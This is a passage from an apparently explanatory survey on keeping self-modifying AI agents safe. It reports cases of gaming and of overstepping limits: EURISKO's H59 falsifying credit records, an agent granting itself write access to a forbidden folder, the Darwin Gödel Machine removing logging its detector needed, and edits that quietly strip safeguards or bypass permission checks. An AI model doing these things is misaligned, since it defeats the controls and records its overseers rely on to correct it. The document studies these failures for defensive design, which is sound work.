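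| Undo? | Only as a whole, because restoring old weights also removes everything learned since | Usually one edit at a time, unless later edits depend on it | Easily, if the system builds a new tree and keeps the old one | With difficulty, because other programs may already have used the changed atoms |

These judgements come from how each encoding works, not from an experiment that compared the same agent in all four.

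Combinator trees work well for limiting what an edited program can access, because a program without names can refer to a file, a setting or another program only if it receives that thing as an input. A designer can keep a spending limit out of a procedure's reach by never passing it in. However, if other programs inspect the tree, Wand's theorem means that an edit may change what those programs do even if the edited program's outputs stay the same.

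An atom graph makes it easy to trace a rule to its author, but a program that can edit the rule may also be able to edit the record of who wrote it.

A person can read every word of a language-model agent's edited prompt and still not know how the model will act on it.

### Whether readable procedures are safer

The case for explicit procedures is that people can find a fault in them before it does any harm. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABench*, tested personal assistants that rewrote parts of their own scaffolds. One assistant wrote a tool that removed private details from a record only on request, when it should have done so by default. In Python, the difference could be as small as this:

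```
def share(record, redact=True):      removes private details unless told not to
def share(record, redact=False):     removes them only if told to
```

If an assistant changed its procedure by editing a file, a reviewer who opened the file could spot the change and reverse it. If the assistant had learned the same habit through training, the reviewer would have no line of text to find.

Monitoring can miss a fault if it looks in the wrong place. Das and colleagues built a monitor that read the written reasoning of one model, Kimi K2.5, to catch harmful responses. It prevented 90% of them when the agent had rewritten its instructions and 89% when it had rewritten its memory procedures, but only 55% when it had rewritten its tools. The reasoning could look harmless when the fault was in the tool's code.

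Readable procedures are also easier for the agent to change. If a safety check is one line of text, the agent can delete that line without changing anything else. If the check were encoded in the agent's weights, the agent could not pick it out, although training for an unrelated purpose might still weaken the check.

The number of edits is another problem. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes Hope, an agent that rewrote its own source code over 161 days while talking to people by email, voice and chat. It made 1,085 commits (saved changes) to itself, and its code reached 175,755 lines. Its review system handled 1,522 attempted edits. A person who spent half an hour reviewing each one would have needed 761 hours, or nearly five hours a day.

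Hope instead used a panel of language models, which blocked 63.5% of attempts in the recent part of the run. That is a strict review, but the figure does not measure how many bad edits passed. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewing models may share the agent's blind spots.

So explicit procedures are safer only if someone or something reliable checks the edits, and the agent cannot edit the checks.

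### EURISKO's self-crediting rule

EURISKO gave each heuristic a score called Worth, from 0 to 1,000, and, other things being equal, ran higher-scoring heuristics in preference to lower-scoring ones. One of the first heuristics it wrote, H59, quickly rose to nearly the highest possible Worth. Lenat was excited but could not see what made H59 so valuable.

Lenat monitored the heuristic H59 and found that whenever EURISKO made a new conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. It therefore received credit for discoveries that other heuristics had made.

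EURISKO generated many heuristics and favoured those with high scores, so a heuristic that raised its own score would do well whether or not it discovered anything. This could happen without any intention to cheat. One such heuristic, H59, changed the record that the scores depended on, so protecting only the scoring code would not have stopped it.

Lenat found this kind of fault especially hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguards written in it. The eventual solution was a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

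Two other episodes show why a system with this much access needs limits. In one, EURISKO had a heuristic that all machine-written heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. That heuristic was one of the first it deleted, which ended the problem. In another run, EURISKO discovered the indivisible symbols that Lisp is built on and became able to damage its own environment by overwriting data attached to them. Lenat wrote that it was then hard to stop EURISKO from doing so.

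### What belongs in the protected core

The evaluator is the most obvious component to protect from modification, because an agent that can edit its own grader can raise its score without improving. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a system that keeps the graders, the hidden test data and the passwords outside the sandboxes in which its self-improving research agent works. The system rejects any edit that changes a protected file by even one byte. If a self-modification produces a suspiciously large gain, the system holds it for review.

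Goals need protection for a similar reason. An office agent told to send accurate reports could make its task easier by changing the goal to sending reports on time. Later edits could then pass a properly run test even if they made the reports less accurate, because the test would only measure whether the reports were on time.

Permissions belong in the core because they determine what the agent can do, including whether it can access the evaluator. The edit log belongs there too, because an agent that can rewrite its log can hide a bad edit or attribute it to something else. H59, for example, succeeded by falsifying a record.

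*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that if an agent can loosen or delete the gate that accepts changes, the gate becomes "another object of optimization". The paper lists possible protections, including hardware limits and outside approval, and notes that each has limitations.

A system cannot repair faults in the parts it is not allowed to modify. In *Infinity Machine*, the people running the system had written two graders that the agent could exploit, and both stayed in use for a full iteration before anyone fixed them. Mathematics is an easier case because proofs can be checked exactly, while the quality of a sales report, for example, cannot. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), an agent may rewrite its whole method for finding proofs, but only the proof checker Lean checks whether a proof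 is correct.

Protection also delays useful changes. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes that an agent should not be able to edit a skill after loading it. Otherwise it could load a verified skill, rewrite it and continue to use it as verified. Under this rule, even a correction that a person approves has to pass verification again before the next session. If the sales routine fails during a session, the agent may have to finish with the faulty version.

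### How an unchanged rule can have a new effect

A rule in the protected core can stop working without changing at all. Suppose the office agent must ask its owner before making any payment over £500. The rule is in the core, but it calls a function called `amount`, which is not:

```
(define (needs-approval payment)       protected
  (> (amount payment) 500))

(define (amount payment)               editable
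  (total payment))
```

For an invoice of £1,200, `amount` returns 1,200, so the agent asks for approval.

The agent then tries to improve its weekly cash forecast. Some suppliers accept instalments, and the forecast has been counting the full price in the first week. The agent changes `amount` to return the size of one instalment:

```
(define (amount payment)
  (/ (total payment) (instalments payment)))
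```

The forecast becomes more accurate, so the edit passes its test. But if the £1,200 invoice has three instalments, `amount` now returns 400 and `needs-approval` returns false, so the agent commits its owner to £1,200 without asking. The protected rule's text hasn't changed, so a digital fingerprint of it would still match.

EURISKO was designed to make this kind of indirect change easy. Its description of one weapon in the naval game pointed to a general entry for weapon types. Any change to the general entry affected the weapon the next time EURISKO used it, even though the weapon's own entry stayed the same. Lenat considered this a major source of the system's power because one correction could update many entries.

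*Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) reports that the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the logging that its hallucination detector relied on. A detector that reads a log cannot find anything the log no longer contains, even if the detector's own code is unchanged.

So and colleagues also tested GEPA, a tool that improves prompts automatically, on an assistant with written rules against using other people's passwords. The final versions from all three GEPA runs kept those rules word for word, but in two of them GEPA had added an instruction to the template for the assistant's notes to log in with whatever password the note contained. The original model still followed the rules. A weaker model misused passwords in 2 of 40 runs with one of these versions and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 with the starting version. Three GEPA runs are too few to show how common this is, but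 they show that both the text around a rule and the model interpreting it can change the rule's effect.

One remedy is to protect everything the rule calls. In the payment example, the core would then include `amount`, `total` and whatever `total` calls, so it could grow until the agent had little left to improve. In a combinator tree, the approval rule would contain its own copy of `amount`, so the edit to the forecast could not affect the rule, but a correction to `amount` would not reach it either. An atom graph allows the edit but makes it easy to list every rule that depends on `amount` before making it.

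The designer can also test what the rule does. After each edit, a fixed program could check that the agent still asks about test payments just over £500, including some made in instalments. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a system that repeats its original safety checks at every release. Such checks protect behaviour as well as text, but only in the cases they cover.

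### Write permissions

The simplest way to enforce a limit is to check every edit when the agent tries to save it. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) describes a study of an agent that could change its own settings. Hossain and Mahmud became interested after a user asked the agent to create a file in a folder it had no permission to write to. The agent added the folder to its list of permitted locations and then created the file.

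The agent's settings were of three kinds. Some gave the agent abilities, such as a new tool. Others set its scope, such as which folders it could write to and who could send it messages. The rest controlled the safety checks. The agent was allowed to change its abilities but not its scope or the checks.

The researchers compared written prohibitions with a program that refused forbidden edits. Some requests named a protected setting, and others described only a goal that the agent could reach by changing one. The table shows how often GPT-5.6 Luna saved a forbidden change.

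| Protection | Request named the setting | Request described a goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 of 36 | 8 of 36 |
| Prompt that listed the settings | 0 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| Prompt that described the forbidden effects | 19 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Program that checked each edit | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Each prompt worked only when the request used similar wording. A prompt that combined the two still let through 4 of 36 forbidden changes, compared with 12 of 36 without protection in the same run. The program let through none, as its code guaranteed. The number of attempts is more useful to know. Across two models and 167 cases, the agents attempted 65 forbidden changes, and if they had attempted none, the same result would have been no evidence that the check worked.

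The check could not distinguish the owner from a stranger who had sent the agent a message, so it refused both. An owner who wanted to change a protected setting had to edit the file directly. The check also covered only the settings tool. An agent with command-line access could rewrite the file without using that tool, and turning on command-line access was one of the changes the agent was allowed to make. An assessor should therefore ask whether any permitted edit lets the agent bypass the limits.

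### Typed interfaces

Types can also enforce a limit if the agent cannot delete them. A MeTTa program can delete its types. L3M, a system for running agents, keeps the type checker where the agent cannot change it.

When an agent starts, L3M (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) creates a token for each of the agent's permissions, such as reading one folder or contacting one website. Every operation on files, the network or other programs needs the right token as an input. The agent can write new tools for itself, but a tool's type lists the tokens it uses, and the type checker rejects any tool that calls an operation without the required token.

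Suppose the office agent writes a tool that adds up sales. Its type might require a token to read the sales folder and no other token. The owner can then be confident, without reading the code, that the tool cannot send email. The type does not show whether the total is right.

Eisenach and colleagues used Lean to prove several of these limits for the code that L3M runs, including that no agent can grant itself permissions or create another agent that starts with more permissions than its creator. They acknowledge gaps in the proofs. For example, the process that builds L3M prevents agents from forging tokens, but they have not proved that it always succeeds.

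### Proofs attached to code

Some limits are too detailed to express as an ordinary type, such as "total spending this month never exceeds £5,000". Proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s, can enforce them. Whoever supplies a program must also supply a proof that it obeys a stated rule. The receiving computer runs a small checker and refuses the program if the proof fails. Finding a proof may take a long time, but checking one is usually quick and doesn't require trusting the program's author.

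A self-modifying agent could submit its edits in the same way. It would have to prove only that each edit follows the rule, whereas a Gödel machine must prove that the edit is worthwhile. Because the checker stays fixed, the agent also avoids the problem that Löb's theorem creates for systems that must trust their successors' proofs. Rice's theorem still implies that a reliable checker must reject some safe programs.

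*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the idea to the actions of AI agents. Before an agent can carry out an operation, such as buying a service, it must prove that the operation stays within the agreed limits in every case that a formal model allows. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and controls access to the operation. The proof does not cover cases that the model leaves out, such as a supplier adding a fee after the order.

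Proofs are harder when a program changes its own instructions as it runs, because the text at the start no longer describes what the processor will do later. Certified self-modifying code comes with a proof that follows these changes. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (2025) presents a logic that treats a program's instructions as part of the computer's memory. Each statement in the logic has three parts:

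- what must be true before the program runs
- what will be true afterwards
- which parts of memory and the processor the program may change.

Suppose a program's instructions are at addresses 100 to 199 and its data is at 200 to 299. If a proof allows changes only to the data addresses, the program cannot alter its own code. Turing's loop for computing reciprocals ended by adding 1 to one of its instructions, so a proof about it would have to allow changes to that instruction's address. The proof would also have to state which instruction the address holds at each stage and show that the loop is correct with both versions.

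Like other proofs about code, this depends on an interpreter with exact rules, so it offers little help with an edited prompt.

### Tracing and undoing changes

Version control shows which edit changed a line of code, but not which line caused a particular action. To explain why the office agent made an unapproved payment, its owner needs a record like this:

1. The agent paid the invoice because `needs-approval` returned false.
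2. `needs-approval` returned false because `amount` returned 400.
3. `amount` returned 400 because of an edit made for the cash forecast.

*A Substrate for Accountable Layered Systems* (Morgan, 2013) describes a system that collects such records automatically. It runs programs in a language similar to Lisp and traces each action to the procedures and data that produced it. It also records the programs that analyse the records. In a demonstration with toy blocks, the AI used its records to work out which of its planning procedures had caused a failure, then learned to plan better.

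EURISKO kept simpler records of how each entry was created. The entry for one weapon shows that Lenat created it on 4 June 1981 at 16:19:46 by editing the entry for a nuclear missile. In entries that EURISKO wrote itself, the slot that held Lenat's name held the name of the responsible heuristic instead. These records helped EURISKO look for patterns in its own work, but H59 shows that they are unreliable if the system's own rules can falsify them.

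In L3M, only the surrounding system can write to an agent's log, and it records each planned action before carrying it out. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* recommends a log in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous entry. Someone who holds a copy of the latest fingerprint can then detect whether anyone else has changed an old entry.

A log can record a language model's prompt and answer, but not the steps by which the weights produced the answer. The model's written reasoning may help, but it is not a reliable record of what caused the answer.

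A good log also makes changes easier to undo. L3M saves the old contents of a file before an agent edits it, so the agent's owner can return the agent and its files to an earlier point. This cannot reverse anything that has left the computer, such as a web request, and neither can switching back from an edited copy. L3M therefore lets agents act freely when it can undo the action or has strictly limited the action's reach, and sends riskier actions to a reviewer.

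### Measured changes in safety

Several studies have measured whether agents become less safe as they modify themselves. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that agents could lose some of their safety training just by collecting memories of earlier work. In one set of tests, some models behaved unsafely with the memory, but none did without it. In another, safety was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that safety can decline even when agents learn only from harmless tasks.

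Das and colleagues tested a wider range of edits. Their assistants worked with the emails, calendar and finances of a fictional person and could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools. After some ordinary tasks, the researchers stopped further changes and gave each assistant new tasks that it could complete safely. They gave the same tasks to a copy that had never changed.

The assistants that had modified themselves completed 47.2% of tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unchanged copies. The modified assistants also failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the unchanged copies failed none. This difference exaggerates the effect, because the researchers had searched for tasks on which the modified assistant failed and the unchanged one did not. Across all the tasks tried during the search, the modified assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 times (32%) and the unchanged ones failed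 833 times (24%). Because the researchers were looking for failures, even these figures do not show how often the assistants would fail in normal use.

Edits to tools and skills led to failures most often, in 56% of the selected tests, compared with 39% for instructions and 37% for memory procedures. A faulty tool repeats the same steps whenever the agent uses it, including on tasks its author never considered.

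*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) found a similar decline in safety when agents collected memories or reused their own tools. Reminders to be safe helped only superficially. But agents that modified themselves while interacting on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not become less safe. The effect therefore depends on what the agent changes and what prompts the change.

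### Safeguards that disappear without visible harm

A safety test can also miss a loss of protection. In the password experiments, So and colleagues gave an assistant four overlapping safeguards. One labelled each password with its owner, and another told the assistant to check a password against the user's own records. With the original model, either of these was enough by itself, so deleting one caused no visible harm.

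The researchers then proposed deleting one safeguard at a time and tested different rules for accepting each deletion. When the rule was to keep any version that solved more tasks, five of six assistants ended up unprotected. A rule that required a statistically significant improvement kept all six protected, because most of the apparent gains from deleting safeguards were due to chance.

The stricter rule failed when a safeguard really did lower the agent's success rate. In a second set of experiments, agents that cleaned up computer files had to ask the owner before deleting anything. When this requirement lowered the success rate by 15 percentage points, all six agents kept it in tests with 20 tasks, but all six lost it in tests with 40 tasks because the larger test was better at detecting the drop. More accurate testing can therefore make an agent less safe if the test measures only success.

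Checking directly for harm was not always enough either. One acceptance rule covered every test task that could reveal password misuse but still allowed three deletions of safeguards. The final assistant misused passwords in 2.5% of runs with the original model and in 57.5% with the weaker Qwen3-30B. An owner who moved to a cheaper model would have discovered the missing safeguards only after the switch.

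So and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to freeze safety text. In the password experiments, freezing all of it preserved the safeguards without lowering task success, though one agent added a new tip elsewhere that discouraged extra account checks. With the file-cleaning agent, freezing only the most important safeguard reduced success by 5 percentage points. The second remedy was to accept a new version only if it stayed safe after losing any one safeguard. This also kept every file-cleaning agent protected but reduced success by 35 percentage points.

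These experiments used deliberately proposed deletions, so they show how acceptance rules respond but don't measure how often agents remove their own safeguards. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) concludes that nobody has established how common such drift is without an attacker. It recommends measuring this by giving agents only harmless material to learn from, repeating a fixed set of safety tests, and recording both the edits agents reject and those they keep.
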